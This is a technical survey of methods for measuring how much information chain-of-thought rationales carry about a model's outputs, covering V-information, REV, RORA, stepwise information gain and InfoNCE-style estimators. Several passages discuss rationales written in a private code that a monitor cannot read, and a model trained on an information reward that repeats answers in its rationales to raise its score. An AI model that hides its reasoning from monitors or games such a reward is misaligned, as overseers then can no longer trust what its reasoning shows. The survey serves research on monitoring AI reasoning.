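Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from a set of intercepted messages in cipher. The messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, since unlimited computation would decipher them, but they are useless to anyone who cannot do that. Xu and colleagues therefore fix a set V of predictors that the reader may use, which they call the *predictive family*. A predictor f receives a rationale z, or nothing, and returns probabilities for the output. The reader's uncertainty is the lowest average loss that any predictor in the family can reach:

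H_V(O|Z) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[z](o)

H_V(O) is the same minimum when the predictors receive nothing. *Usable information*, or V-information, is the difference:

I_V(Z→O) = H_V(O) − H_V(O|Z)

For every predictor, the family must include a counterpart that ignores its input, which ensures that usable information is never negative. If V contains all functions, I_V is Shannon's mutual information. If V contains only linear regressions with a fixed spread, I_V is R² multiplied by the variance of the outcome. In most research on language models, V contains every possible setting of one model's weights, and researchers approximate the minimum by fine-tuning.

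The arrow in the notation matters because usable information can differ between the two directions. A reader with an ordinary computer can multiply two large primes, but can't easily recover them from their product. Usable information is also easier to estimate than Shannon information. Xu and colleagues prove that, for typical families, the estimation error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples, though it grows with the richness of the family. But the result depends on both the rationale and the reader, so *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) calls the measure observer-relative.

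For rationales, the most relevant form conditions on the prompt:

I_V(Z→O|X) = H_V(O|X) − H_V(O|X,Z)

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes this kind of quantity as the information usable beyond a given variable. Unlike Shannon's version, it can be positive even when the rationale is a function of the prompt. Suppose a prompt gives the positions of two switches, each up or down with equal probability, and the question is whether exactly one is up. The reader is a logistic regression, which adds up a weighted score for each input and converts the total into a probability. No choice of weights predicts the answer better than chance, because knowing one switch's position leaves both answers equally likely, so H_V(O|X) is 1 bit. Now add a rationale that reads "they differ" or "they match". The regression can put all its weight on that input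 and predict the answer with near certainty, so the usable information is 1 bit. The Shannon information I(O;Z|X) is zero, because the prompt already determined both the rationale and the answer.

Computation can create usable information, although the data processing inequality prevents it from creating Shannon information. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that features a researcher computes from a dataset have the same effect, adding no new information but making existing information easier to use. Similarly, a mathematics problem fixes its correct answer, so a worked solution adds no Shannon information about that answer, yet most readers need the working to reach it. Greedy decoding forces I(O;Z|X) to zero, but usable information can still be positive because it measures the reader's uncertainty rather than the model's.

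Usable information can also be far below Shannon information. A rationale written in a private cipher may determine the output completely and still be useless to a monitor that lacks the key. This gap lets Anwar and colleagues explain how a monitor of reasoning may beat a monitor of outputs. If the reasoning spells out what the output code leaves implicit, a limited monitor may extract more about cheating from the reasoning, even though the code contains at least as much information about it.

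### REV and the empty explanation

In *REV*, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022) set out to measure only what a rationale adds beyond repeating the answer. A more obvious test is to train one model to predict the answer from the question, train another to predict it from the question and the rationale, and compare them, but a rationale can do well on that test by repeating the answer.

1. Turn the question and the answer into one plain statement, the *vacuous rationale* b. For the question of where to keep mushrooms fresh and the answer "refrigerator", b says that mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator.
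2. Fine-tune a language model g′ to predict the correct answer from b alone, on examples from a training set.
3. Fine-tune a second model g to predict it from b together with a human-written rationale.
4. For a new rationale z and an answer o, compute log g(o|z,b) − log g′(o|b), and average over the test set.

A positive score means the rationale supports the answer with something beyond the restatement, and a score near zero means it adds nothing. A negative score usually means the rationale points to some other answer. Single examples can have negative scores even though average usable information cannot be negative, because the predictor that is best on average may do worse with the rationale than without it on a particular example.

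Chen and colleagues tested REV on four datasets with human-written rationales. ECQA and CoS-E have multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, QuaRTz has questions about qualitative relationships, and e-SNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another. They fine-tuned the model T5 Large to produce rationales in three ways. The scores are on REV's own scale, not in bits.

| Dataset | Human rationale for the correct answer | Model explains the correct answer it was given | Model answers, then explains | Model explains, then answers |
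|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| CoS-E | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| QuaRTz | 1.39 | 1.37 | 1.34 | 1.02 |
| e-SNLI | 0.075 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.005 |

Scores on e-SNLI are low because its rationales mostly follow a template, such as "A implies B". On CoS-E, where the human rationales are known to be poor, the model's explanations for answers it was given scored higher than the human ones.

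For ECQA, the researchers also compared REV with two older accuracy-based metrics, Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability (LAS) and Rationale Quality (RQ). Unlike REV, both gave high scores to the vacuous rationales. Crowdworkers rated the four kinds of rationale for 230 questions, and their ranking matched REV's, whereas the older metrics reversed the last two. A further test used 250 rationales that GPT-3 had written for correct answers. For 80% of them, the sign of the REV score agreed with people's judgement of whether the rationale supported the answer. LAS and RQ gave more than half of them a score of zero, which leaves it unclear whether those rationales support the answer.

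Individual REV scores are less reassuring than the averages. Chen and colleagues tested REV on 250 sentences from a knowledge base that contained the answer but were irrelevant to the question. These averaged 0.26, against 1.14 for the human rationales. But for the question of where to put a car near your house, the sentence "Driveways are located in cars" scored 0.43, while the human explanation scored 0.48. In another test, they added noise to the model's input until its answers degraded. At one noise level, the model said that a day of housework leads to backache, and explained that backache means being unable to move backwards or forwards in a straight line. That scored 1.33, almost the same as the 1.36 for its original answer and explanation.

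Chen and colleagues note that REV does not measure whether an answer is correct. They applied it to chains of thought that GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA wrote for a set of everyday-knowledge questions. GPT-3 answered 77% of the questions correctly, and its chains of thought had an average REV score of 0.92. LaMDA answered 59% correctly, with an average score of 0.99. For each model, chains of thought scored about the same whether the answer was right or wrong. The models mostly wrote rationales that supported whatever answer they gave.

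The ranking of the models is more troubling for testing whether an explanation carried the decision. Only a model that explains before it answers can use its explanation to decide, yet this kind of model has the lowest REV score on every dataset. Part of the reason is that Chen and colleagues made this model choose the most likely of the listed answers, which they say weakens the match between rationale and answer. Still, a model that already has the answer can write a rationale to suit it, and REV gives higher scores to rationales that fit the answer.

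### Label leakage and RORA

*Label leakage* occurs when a rationale states or paraphrases the answer, so that a reader can predict the answer without following any reasoning. REV's baseline is supposed to cancel this effect, since b also contains the answer. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, object that the baseline works only if it leaves some doubt about the answer. A perfect reader would recover the answer from b every time, so every rationale would score zero. They also found that a rationale that merely restated the question scored 0.436 on REV, presumably because the second model had the original question and the baseline model did not.

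Their own metric, RORA, omits the vacuous statement and tries to train a reader that cannot exploit leaks. It works in three stages.

Jiang and colleagues first train a small, simple model to predict the answer from the rationale alone. They reason that such a model is too weak to follow an argument and will rely on words that give away the answer. They then calculate how much each word contributes to the model's predictions, average this over the dataset, and mark the words whose average is above a threshold.

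Next, a second model rewrites the marked passages once for each possible answer. For example, "The answer is True" gets a version that says "False", while the example's labeled correct answer stays the same. The model usually leaves words unchanged if they have little to do with the answer, so the method can mark many words without destroying the argument.

Finally, the reader trains on all the versions together, with a penalty if its predictions are better for some versions than for others. This technique, *invariant risk minimization*, pushes the reader to ignore whatever differs between versions. The score is the average log-probability that this reader gives to the correct answer, minus the average for a reader given only the question.

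Blanking out the marked words would be easier, but blanks also leak information about them. In English, "not" follows an auxiliary verb, so the position of a blank and the form of the next verb can reveal that the missing words were a negation.

The main test used StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several facts to answer, such as whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. The researchers scored the original human rationales, the same rationales with a final sentence added to give the answer, a restatement of the question and answer, and the added sentence alone. The "no leak removal" row shows the plain comparison of readers with and without the rationale.

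| Metric | Human rationale | Human rationale plus answer | Restatement | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |
| No leak removal | 0.121 | 0.673 | 0.505 | 0.673 |
| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| RQ | 0.138 | 0.406 | 0.376 | 0.406 |

Without leak removal, a single sentence that gives away the answer scores more than five times as much as a list of relevant facts. Its score of 0.673 equals 0.97 bits if the logarithms are natural, close to the maximum of 1 bit for a balanced yes-or-no answer. RORA gives the human rationale nearly the same score with and without the giveaway, and gives the two empty explanations a much lower one. LAS is undefined for the giveaway sentence alone because it averages over leaking and non-leaking rationales, and every such rationale leaks.

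REV did better on ECQA, where every question has its own set of answers. It scored the human rationales at 0.284, the restatements at 0.013 and the bare answers at −0.010. RORA ranked them in the same order, with scores of 1.30, 0.325 and 0.025. REV's failure on StrategyQA may therefore be largely due to the fixed pair of labels, which makes a leak easy to learn.

Jiang and colleagues also had four language models write rationales for StrategyQA and asked crowdworkers to rate them on a scale from −1 to 3. The average ratings were 2.69 for GPT-4, 2.32 for GPT-3.5, 1.16 for Llama2-7B and 0.39 for Flan-T5 Large. RORA ranked the models in the same order, with scores of 0.283, 0.253, 0.100 and 0.061, while REV scored Flan-T5 Large highest. For individual rationales, the correlation with the ratings was 0.05 for REV and 0.36 for RORA, which is still too weak to judge any single rationale. RORA's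 result also depends on a tuning choice, since a heavy penalty in the third stage drives all the scores towards zero.

Removing leaks makes sense for judging how well a text explains an answer, but is less clearly right for finding out what a model's output depended on. If the output depends only on a closing "so the answer is forest", RORA discards that sentence as a leak and scores the argument before it, which had no effect on the output.

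### Information gain step by step

A score for a whole rationale doesn't show where the information comes from. Ton, Taufiq and Liu (2025), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory*, score each step separately. Write A for the correct answer and z₁, …, z_j for the first j steps. The *information gain* of step j is the average of

log p(A|x,z₁,…,z_j) − log p(A|x,z₁,…,z_j₋₁)

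To estimate how much information each reasoning step adds about the correct answer, the method fine-tunes a separate language model, the supervisor, to predict that answer from the question and an unfinished chain of thought. No one has to label the individual steps as right or wrong. The method assumes that once a model attempts a necessary operation it never learned, neither that step nor any later one adds information about the correct answer. A sudden drop in information gain should therefore mark where the reasoning failed.

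Two common alternatives also work without labelled steps. An outcome reward model predicts from the unfinished reasoning whether the final answer will be correct. Math-Shepherd generates several continuations from each step and counts how many reach the correct answer. Both can identify the wrong step as the error if the error is predictable in advance. Ton and colleagues showed this with an artificial task of five operations on a list of five integers, in which the third operation went wrong exactly when a certain number from the second operation was above 150. The outcome model could predict the failure after the second step. Information gain classified steps as right or wrong with 96% accuracy, compared with 77% for the outcome model and 60% for Math-Shepherd, which flagged every correct step as an error.

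In a later test, Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, calculated 3x, 2y and 3x + 2y for random numbers below 100,000. It got the three steps right 80%, 98% and 42% of the time, and the information gains were 0.67, 0.24 and 0.027 respectively. The outcome model's estimate was 0.24 at every step, because the size of the two numbers largely determined whether Llama would fail. Information gain detected about half of the individual wrong steps and wrongly flagged 2% of the right ones.

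For a third experiment, GPT-4 rewrote solutions to school mathematics problems so that every multiplication was wrong (in one, twice 12 pages came to 46). The researchers then selected solutions so that subtraction, which was always correct, appeared only alongside faulty multiplication. Information gain was 0.026 for multiplication and about 1 for addition, subtraction and division. The outcome model gave low scores to both multiplication and subtraction, so its scores did not distinguish between them. When used to classify single steps, however, information gain wrongly flagged 62% of the correct ones.

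The most realistic test used PRM800K, a set of model-written solutions to competition problems in which people have labelled each step. The average information gain was 0.168 for correct steps, 0.058 for incorrect ones and −0.011 for neutral ones. The positive average for incorrect steps contradicts the assumption behind the method. A wrong step may still narrow down the answer, or the model may recover from it later. Information gain separated correct from incorrect steps with 74% accuracy, against 69% for the outcome model, but it wrongly flagged 37% of correct steps, against 18% for the outcome model.

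In the arithmetic task, the prompt states x and y, which fix 3x + 2y, so every later step has a Shannon gain of exactly zero. The gain that Ton and colleagues report for this task therefore cannot be conditional mutual information, as they present it. The 0.67 for the first step is usable information, which measures how much easier the sum was for the supervisor once the text contained 3x. The figures are averages per token of the answer.

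The supervisor predicts the correct answer, not the model's output. If an error in the third step leads a model to the wrong output, that step decided the output, yet its information gain is close to zero. So the method can help locate errors, but it would be misleading as a measure of which steps carried a decision.

### What a trained reader can establish

When the target is the model's own output, a positive score on new examples shows that the rationale helps this kind of reader predict that output, which is often what matters for monitoring. But the reader has trained on thousands of rationales paired with their answers, and may have learned templates or habits of phrasing that mean nothing to a person or to a monitor without such training. A low score is weaker evidence, because a larger reader or one with more training might have scored higher.

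A usable-information score cannot show that the model used the rationale. In the previous section, a positive I(O;Z|X) was enough to show that a visible chain of thought influences the output, but a reader's score can be positive simply because the reader is bad at understanding the prompt. In the common-cause model, the rationale and answer both come from a hint in the prompt, so I(O;Z|X) is zero. Suppose the hint is hidden in the two switches, so that the model can work it out but a logistic regression cannot. The regression does no better than chance without the rationale and is almost certain of the answer with it. Its score is 1 bit, even though replacing the rationale would not change any of the model's answers.

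The same situation occurs in the experiments. The researchers told GPT-4 the answer before it wrote its rationales, and those rationales had the highest RORA score among the four models.

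## Estimating information from the model's own probabilities

Mutual information is usually hard to measure because researchers have samples but not the probabilities behind them, as Poole, Ozair and colleagues note in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019). It is easier to measure for a language model because an evaluator can compute p(o|x,z) exactly, without training a reader. The evaluator feeds the model the prompt, the rationale and the output in a single pass and multiplies the probabilities of the output tokens.

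That gives only half of what the score needs. I(O;Z|X) is the average of

log₂ p(o|x,z) − log₂ p(o|x)

and p(o|x) is the probability of the output averaged over all the rationales the model might have written:

p(o|x) = Σ p(z|x) p(o|x,z)

The sum has one term for every possible text, so evaluators replace it with an average over a sample of rationales. Everything that can go wrong in principle comes from this replacement. (If a provider doesn't reveal the probabilities of text that an evaluator supplies, only samples are left, and the problem becomes much harder.)

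### The group estimate

Anwar and colleagues estimate the information as follows.

1. Sample n rollouts for the same prompt, which gives n rationales and n outputs.
2. Score every output under every rationale. With 16 rollouts this takes 256 scores.
3. For each output, average its n probabilities. The average stands in for p(o|x).
4. Take the log ratio of the output's probability under its own rationale to that average.

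For rollout i, this gives

Î_i = log₂ p(o_i|x,z_i) − log₂ [ (1/n) Σ p(o_i|x,z_k) ]

where the sum runs over all n rationales z_k in the group, including z_i. Averaging over rollouts and prompts gives the estimate of I(O;Z|X). Anwar and colleagues use groups of 16 and also divide each score by the number of tokens in the output. The same formula appears with groups of eight in a follow-up by Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), *Monitorability Is Trainable*. Both papers use the estimate as a training reward, and the training algorithm already samples a group of rollouts for each prompt, so the only extra cost is the scoring.

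An output scores zero if it is equally likely after every rationale in the group. A single rollout can score below zero, for example when a model argues for A and then answers B.

### A guessing game with a limit

The formula is a form of *InfoNCE*, a method from 2018 that turns the estimation of information into a guessing game. A player sees one output and all n rationales, and has to guess which rationale came before that output. The best possible player gives the true rationale the probability

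p(o_i|x,z_i) / Σ p(o_i|x,z_k)

and the score is then

Î_i = log₂ n + log₂ (the probability given to the true rationale)

Before seeing the output, the player has log₂ n bits of uncertainty about which of the n rationales is correct. The score is how much of this uncertainty the output removes. A probability is at most 1, so the second term is never positive and no rollout can score more than log₂ n. This limit is 4 bits for 16 rollouts and 3 bits for 8. *Symmetries and phase diagrams with real-space mutual information neural estimation* (2021), a physics paper, derives the same limit and notes that it is not a problem there because the quantities it studies share only a few bits.

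Most uses of InfoNCE train a neural network to play this game. Poole and colleagues show that the best strategy is to score each pair by its log conditional probability. A language model computes this directly, so no extra training is needed.

### Bounds from both sides

Poole and colleagues prove that the group estimate is too low on average. They also show that leaving the output's own rationale out of the average makes the estimate too high, so the two versions bracket the true value.

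The first estimate is too low because a rationale tends to make its own output more likely, so including it in the group average makes that output look more common than it is. If m is the group average, the output of a rollout picked at random from the n is a random draw from m, because each rationale in the group is equally likely to be the one behind it. The estimate uses m(o) where the true value uses p(o|x), so its average shortfall is the average of log₂ m(o) − log₂ p(o|x) over draws from m. This is the KL divergence D(m‖p(O|x)), which cannot be negative.

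Now let q be the average over only the other n − 1 rationales. Those rationales are sampled independently of the output, so the output is still a draw from p(O|x) given q, and the estimate exceeds the true value by D(p(O|x)‖q) on average. The same argument applies to any substitute for p(o|x) that doesn't depend on the rollout. Both bounds hold only on average, so the estimate from a particular group can violate either one.

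Suppose half of a model's rationales argue for A and half for B, and the model follows its rationale 90% of the time. The two answers are equally common overall, so the true mutual information between rationale and answer is 1 bit minus the 0.469 bits of uncertainty in a 90/10 split, or 0.531 bits.

In groups of two, both rationales argue for the same answer half the time. Each output is then equally likely under either rationale, so both versions of the estimate are zero. In the other half, the rationales disagree. If the average includes the output's own rationale, each output's average probability is (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 0.5, which happens to be correct, and the average score is 0.531 bits. Over all groups, the lower bound is half of this, 0.27 bits. If the average leaves out the output's own rationale, an output that follows its rationale scores log₂(0.9/0.1), or 3.17 bits, and one that goes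 against it scores −3.17. The average score is then 2.54 bits when the rationales disagree and 1.27 bits over all groups, which is more than the 1 bit of uncertainty there was to remove.

Larger groups bring the bounds together:

| Rollouts per prompt | Ceiling, bits | Own rationale included | Own rationale left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.27 | 1.27 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.41 | 0.76 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.47 | 0.61 |
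| 16 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 64 | 6 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

The gap shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. *Tight Mutual Information Estimation With Contrastive Fenchel-Legendre Optimization* (2021) shows that the lower bound approaches the true value as the group grows. Both versions use the same 256 scores, so an evaluator can report both without computing more. The distance between them shows how much the group size matters, even when the true value is unknown.

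### Short answers and long outputs

For a multiple-choice question with four options, the output's entropy limits the information to 2 bits, so a ceiling of 4 bits is high enough. The evaluator can also remove the noise from sampling answers by computing the probability of every option under every rationale, not just the option the model picked. The main risk is that the model spreads its probability over several ways of writing the same answer, such as "A", "(A)" and "forest". This is easy to check, because the probabilities of the listed options then add up to much less than 1.

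Information is harder to estimate for long outputs. If a model has 1,024 equally likely rationales for a programming task, and each leads to a different program, the true value is 10 bits. In a group of 16, the rationales are nearly always all different, so the estimate is just under 4 bits. Leaving out the output's own rationale doesn't fix this, because the other rationales give the program almost no probability and the log ratio has no upper limit. Poole and colleagues found the same pattern in artificial data where they knew the true value. The lower estimates levelled off at the logarithm of the group size, and the leave-one-out version had large errors and varied widely when groups were small. None of the methods they tried was both accurate and stable when the information was large and the group small.

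An estimate close to log₂ n therefore shows only that there is at least about that much information. Doubling the group size tests whether the ceiling is limiting the estimate. If it is, the estimate rises by almost a full bit with each doubling; otherwise it hardly moves. In this example, getting close to 10 bits would take well over a thousand rollouts per prompt.

When an evaluator cares about only one property of a long output, a single pass does not give p(y|x,z), so they have to sample several outputs for each rationale and label them for that property.

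### Temperature

The sampler's *temperature* controls how much it flattens or sharpens the model's probabilities before drawing a token. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, higher values make unlikely tokens more common, and values close to zero approach greedy decoding. Anwar and colleagues sampled at 1.2 in their first paper and at 1.0 in the programming experiment of their second.

Temperature changes the true value being estimated. In the example above, raising the answer's temperature from 1 to 1.2 makes the model follow its rationale 86% of the time instead of 90%, and the true value falls from 0.531 to 0.42 bits. At 0.5, the model follows its rationale 99% of the time, and the value rises to 0.90 bits. Lowering the temperature of the rationales instead lowers the value, because the rationales then vary less. A score therefore describes a model at one temperature, ideally the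 one its users get.

Sampling answers at one temperature and scoring them at another is an error. If the model in the example answers at 1.2 and the evaluator scores the answers at 1, the estimate is 0.41 bits even with an unlimited group. A larger mismatch can make the estimate negative. Answers sampled at 3 and scored at 1 give −0.18 bits, although the true value is 0.09. In the guessing game, this corresponds to a player who does worse than someone guessing at random because they have the wrong probabilities.

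If outputs come from the distribution used to score them, the average cannot stay below zero over many rollouts, so a persistently negative estimate is a sign that they came from a different distribution. For hard mathematics problems, Anwar and colleagues report averages of −0.17 and −0.23 bits per token in two training conditions, taken over the last 100 steps of three runs. Dividing by length cannot explain these negative averages, because each possible output's expected contribution, summed over the rationales in the group, is zero or more before the division. The temperature may not explain them either, since it would have to exceed about 2.2 to make the average negative in the two-answer example. Anwar and colleagues also generate rollouts with one program and compute probabilities with another, so a disagreement between the two programs is another possible cause. An evaluator can test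 for this by recording each token's probability when it is sampled and comparing it with the probability used for scoring.

### Output length

Anwar and colleagues divide the estimate by output length so that training doesn't reward needlessly long outputs. The result is in bits per token and is no longer mutual information. In the example, if a model answers with the single token "A", the result is 0.531 bits per token. If it always writes a five-token sentence in which only the letter varies, the result drops to 0.106, although a reader learns exactly as much from the rationale as before.

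Dividing by the number of tokens also hides the ceiling, which becomes 4 bits divided by that number. The highest average that Anwar and colleagues report for their main model on programming tasks is 0.030 nats, or 0.043 bits, per token. A program can reach that score only if it has at most 92 tokens. The estimate was at its limit if typical programs were about that long but not if they were much shorter, and the per-token figure alone doesn't show which is true.

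A per-token figure can also seem too small when compared with a total, such as the 0.531 bits that a monitor needs for 90% accuracy on a balanced property. Over 92 tokens, 0.043 bits per token amounts to 4 bits about the output, though some or none of those bits may concern the property. Reporting the total in bits and the average length next to the per-token figure avoids both mistakes.

Comparisons between models have the same weakness. Anwar and colleagues found that the estimate on the programming tasks was almost 100 times smaller for a DeepSeek reasoning model than for their other models. Its reasoning may matter less to its programs, but the estimate would also shrink if the programs were longer or if the model wrote nearly the same program every time. One can test the last explanation by averaging the existing values of −log₂ m(o) over the sampled outputs, which estimates the output's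 entropy, again slightly too low. Dividing the total information by this entropy gives the share of the uncertainty that the rationale removes.

*Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction* (2025) handles length differently, by averaging the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities over the tokens of the correct answer. It calls the entropy of a whole answer intractable to compute. The average reflects how certain the model is at each position. A rationale that makes the model certain of a wrong token lowers the entropy just as much as one that makes it certain of the right token, so a large reduction may reflect misplaced confidence.

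### Rationales that quote the answer

If each rationale in the example ends by naming the answer it argues for, and the model then repeats that answer 99.9% of the time, the estimate rises from 0.531 to 0.99 bits, although the arguments haven't changed. The effect is larger for long outputs, such as programs. If every rationale contains a full draft of its program, each output is nearly certain after its own rationale and almost impossible after the others, so the estimate reaches its maximum.

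Quoting the answer in a rationale raises the score only if the rollouts reach different answers. Anwar and colleagues point out that when all the rationales in a group lead to the same answer, each predicts it equally well.

Anwar and colleagues measured how often their models' rationales quoted the complete answer. In mathematics, 76% of rationales did so when models were trained with the information reward, and 84% did when models were trained only for correctness, so quoting the answer is a normal part of how models write out a derivation. When the task was to translate theorems into Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, the complete output appeared in 53% of rationales with the information reward and in none without it. Anwar and colleagues interpret this as drafting, since the models sometimes corrected the draft before answering. Deleting all the copied passages changed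 a monitor's accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points. This suggests that the monitor didn't rely much on the copies, but it doesn't show how much of the information estimate came from them.

In another experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on difficult science questions with the estimate as its reward. Under an ordinary prompt, 3.8% of rationales contained the answer at least twice. The share was 26% when the prompt explained the estimator and how to exploit it, and 55% when the prompt said only that the evaluator rewards reasoning that makes the answer predictable. The estimates under these two prompts were 14% and 26% higher, respectively, than under the ordinary prompt. Anwar and colleagues do not consider these differences meaningful, and three conditions are too few to show that copying the answer caused them, but the estimate was higher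 when more rationales repeated the answer.

To find out how much of an estimate comes from rationales quoting the answer, an evaluator can cut each rationale just before it first states the answer and score the outputs again. If the estimate falls sharply, the rationales were mostly conveying the stated answer. The cut also forces the model to answer earlier than it normally would, so some of the drop may come from losing the reasoning that followed the cut.

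### Scoring with another model, or with no rationale

An estimate based on a model's own probabilities fully counts information written in a private code, as in the equation-solving experiment. Anwar and colleagues suggest using the probabilities of a different model, such as the monitor, so that reasoning it can't decode would score very low. They did not test this and expect it to make estimation harder.

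The lower bound still holds when a monitor replaces the original model. Poole and colleagues prove this for any way of scoring the pairs, and the reason is that a player with worse probabilities in the guessing game can only do worse on average. A clearly positive estimate from a monitor therefore means that the information is there and that the monitor can use it. A low estimate may mean that the rationale is encoded or just that the monitor is weak. Testing the same monitor on plainly written rationales for the same task helps distinguish the two. The upper bound no longer holds because it requires the true p(o|x,z), so an evaluator who wants both bounds has to use the original model.

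Deleting the rationale and using the probability that the model then gives the output is a way to estimate p(o|x) with less compute. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) do this for mathematical answers in *Momentum for Reasoning*, again dividing by length. The method takes one extra pass over each answer and needs no group. They warn that the result is not the true p(o|x), which averages over the rationales that the model would have written.

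By the argument about stand-ins, the shortcut overestimates the information on average, at least before the division by length, and the error can be very large. If the model in the example picks A 99% of the time when it has no rationale, the shortcut gives 2.86 bits for an answer that has only 1 bit of entropy. The earlier filler model needs twenty tokens of any kind to find the right answer, so the true information is zero, but the shortcut gives infinity on the half of the prompts where deleting the tokens changes the answer. The shortcut measures the effect of deleting the rationale, which is useful to know but is a different quantity. An estimate above the output's entropy is a clear sign of this error. When the error is less obvious, comparing the estimate with a group estimate from the same rollouts will reveal it.

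## Estimating information from samples, and the bias in high dimensions

The group estimate needs the model's token probabilities, which some providers do not reveal. Researchers also often replace a text with an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a neural network computes to represent the text, or study *activations*, the numbers inside a model as it runs. Token probabilities don't directly give the distribution of embeddings or activations. In all these cases, the evaluator has to estimate the information from samples alone, each a rationale paired with an output.

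### Counting

Suppose a judge sorts rationales into ten types and outputs into ten types, and the two are independent. An evaluator enters 500 rollouts in a 10-by-10 table and calculates the *plug-in* estimate of mutual information, which treats the observed proportions as the true probabilities. The true mutual information is zero, but the estimate averages about 0.117 bits, close to what a monitor needs for 70% accuracy on a balanced property.

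The rollouts never spread over the 100 cells exactly as independence predicts, and the formula counts every deviation as information. Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, derives the size of the error from the errors in three entropies. Let p be the true probability of a cell and p̂ its observed proportion among n samples. The function −p ln p curves downwards, so random scatter in p̂ lowers its average. To a first approximation, the loss is half the curvature, 1/p, times the variance of p̂, which is p(1 − p)/n. Over k cells the loss in nats adds up to

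½ Σ (1/p) · p(1 − p)/n = (k − 1)/2n

Mutual information is the entropy of the rows plus the entropy of the columns minus the entropy of the cells. For r rows and s columns, its bias is therefore

−(r − 1)/2n − (s − 1)/2n + (rs − 1)/2n = (r − 1)(s − 1)/2n

In the example this is 81/1000 nats, or 0.117 bits. The *Miller–Madow correction* subtracts it. Bâ applies the correction to an invented insurance portfolio with three age groups and four sizes of claim, where age and claims share only 0.014 bits. With 100 customers the bias is 0.043 bits, three times the true value. Subtracting the bias corrects the average estimate but doesn't reduce the scatter between samples, which is about 0.03 bits here, so a single corrected estimate is still a poor measure of such a weak dependence.

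Adding prompts reduces the scatter of the estimate but not its bias. A conditional estimate needs a separate table for each prompt, so n is the number of rollouts per prompt. With two types of rationale, two answers and 16 rollouts per prompt, the bias is 1/32 nats, or 0.045 bits, however many prompts the evaluator uses.

An evaluator who only wants to know whether any dependence exists can use the bias instead of removing it. Under independence, 2n times the plug-in estimate in nats approximately follows a chi-square distribution with (r − 1)(s − 1) degrees of freedom. In the 10-by-10 table, the estimate must exceed about 0.15 bits to reject independence at the 5% level. Bâ points out that the correction doesn't change the outcome of this test, because the threshold moves by the same amount.

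All of this assumes that the typical cell holds several samples. Whole rationales break that assumption because a model rarely writes the same text twice. If all n rationales are different and the four possible answers are equally common, each rationale appears with only one answer and so seems to determine it. The plug-in estimate is then 2 bits. The Miller–Madow correction for n rows and four columns is about 1.5 nats, or 2.16 bits, so the corrected estimate is about −0.16 bits. Neither estimate depends on whether the rationales determine the answers or are unrelated to them.

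*Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) documents the same breakdown in small neural networks. These networks divide their possible inputs into regions according to which units are active, and the researchers estimated the information between an input's region and its label. When there was less than one occupied region per 20 samples, the Miller–Madow correction averaged 0.11 bits, less than the variation between training runs. When there were more than six per 20 samples, the correction averaged 3.7 bits and the average corrected estimate was −1.15 bits, although mutual information cannot be negative.

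Three other, more elaborate corrections also failed, but less noticeably. With more than nine regions per ten samples, they left the estimate within 0.07 bits of its maximum, the entropy of the labels. When nearly every region holds one sample, the entropy of the regions and the joint entropy need almost the same correction, so the two corrections nearly cancel. The spread between training runs also fell from 0.148 bits in the well-sampled cases to 0.025 bits in the poorly sampled ones, so a small spread is not evidence of a small bias.

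### Neighbours, critics and noise

Other estimators avoid tables by treating each text's embedding as a point in space. The best known is KSG, after Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, who published it in 2004. For each rollout, it finds the distance to the k-th nearest other rollout, where two rollouts are close only if both their rationales and their outputs are close. It then counts how many rationales lie within that distance, n_z, and how many outputs do, n_o. If rationale and output depend on each other, rollouts with similar rationales tend to have similar outputs, so there are few extra points in either count. The estimate in nats is

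Î = ψ(k) + ψ(N) − average of [ψ(n_z + 1) + ψ(n_o + 1)]

where N is the number of rollouts and ψ, the digamma function, is close to a logarithm for large values.

KSG usually underestimates mutual information in high dimensions. It assumes that the probability density hardly changes within a neighbourhood, but in hundreds of dimensions, points are so far apart that even the nearest neighbours span most of the structure. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, built a test in which two sets of ten hidden variables share 4 bits and fixed random networks turn each set into 500 numbers. KSG's estimates ranged from 1 to 2.8 bits.

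Identical points cause a separate error. In five of the networks in *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets*, between 23% and 78% of inputs had exactly the same activations in the last hidden layer. The KSG estimate was negative for four of these networks, although a plug-in estimate gave 0.4 to 0.9 bits. The distance from a tied point to its k-th neighbour is zero, so the neighbourhood contains the whole group of tied points instead of k points. Short answers could cause the same problem, since identical answers have identical embeddings.

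Another family trains a neural network, the *critic*, to give a high score f(z,o) to real pairs and a low score to pairs in which an evaluator has shuffled the outputs. MINE and NWJ both turn the scores into a lower bound on mutual information, in nats:

MINE: average of f over real pairs − ln(average of exp f over shuffled pairs)

NWJ: average of f over real pairs − average of exp(f − 1) over shuffled pairs

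With infinite data, both estimates reach the true value when the critic f equals the log of the ratio between a pair's probability among real pairs and its probability among shuffled pairs, plus 1 for NWJ. A poorly trained critic makes either estimate too low. The other errors come from averaging the exponential over shuffled pairs, because a few that happen to match can account for nearly all of the average.

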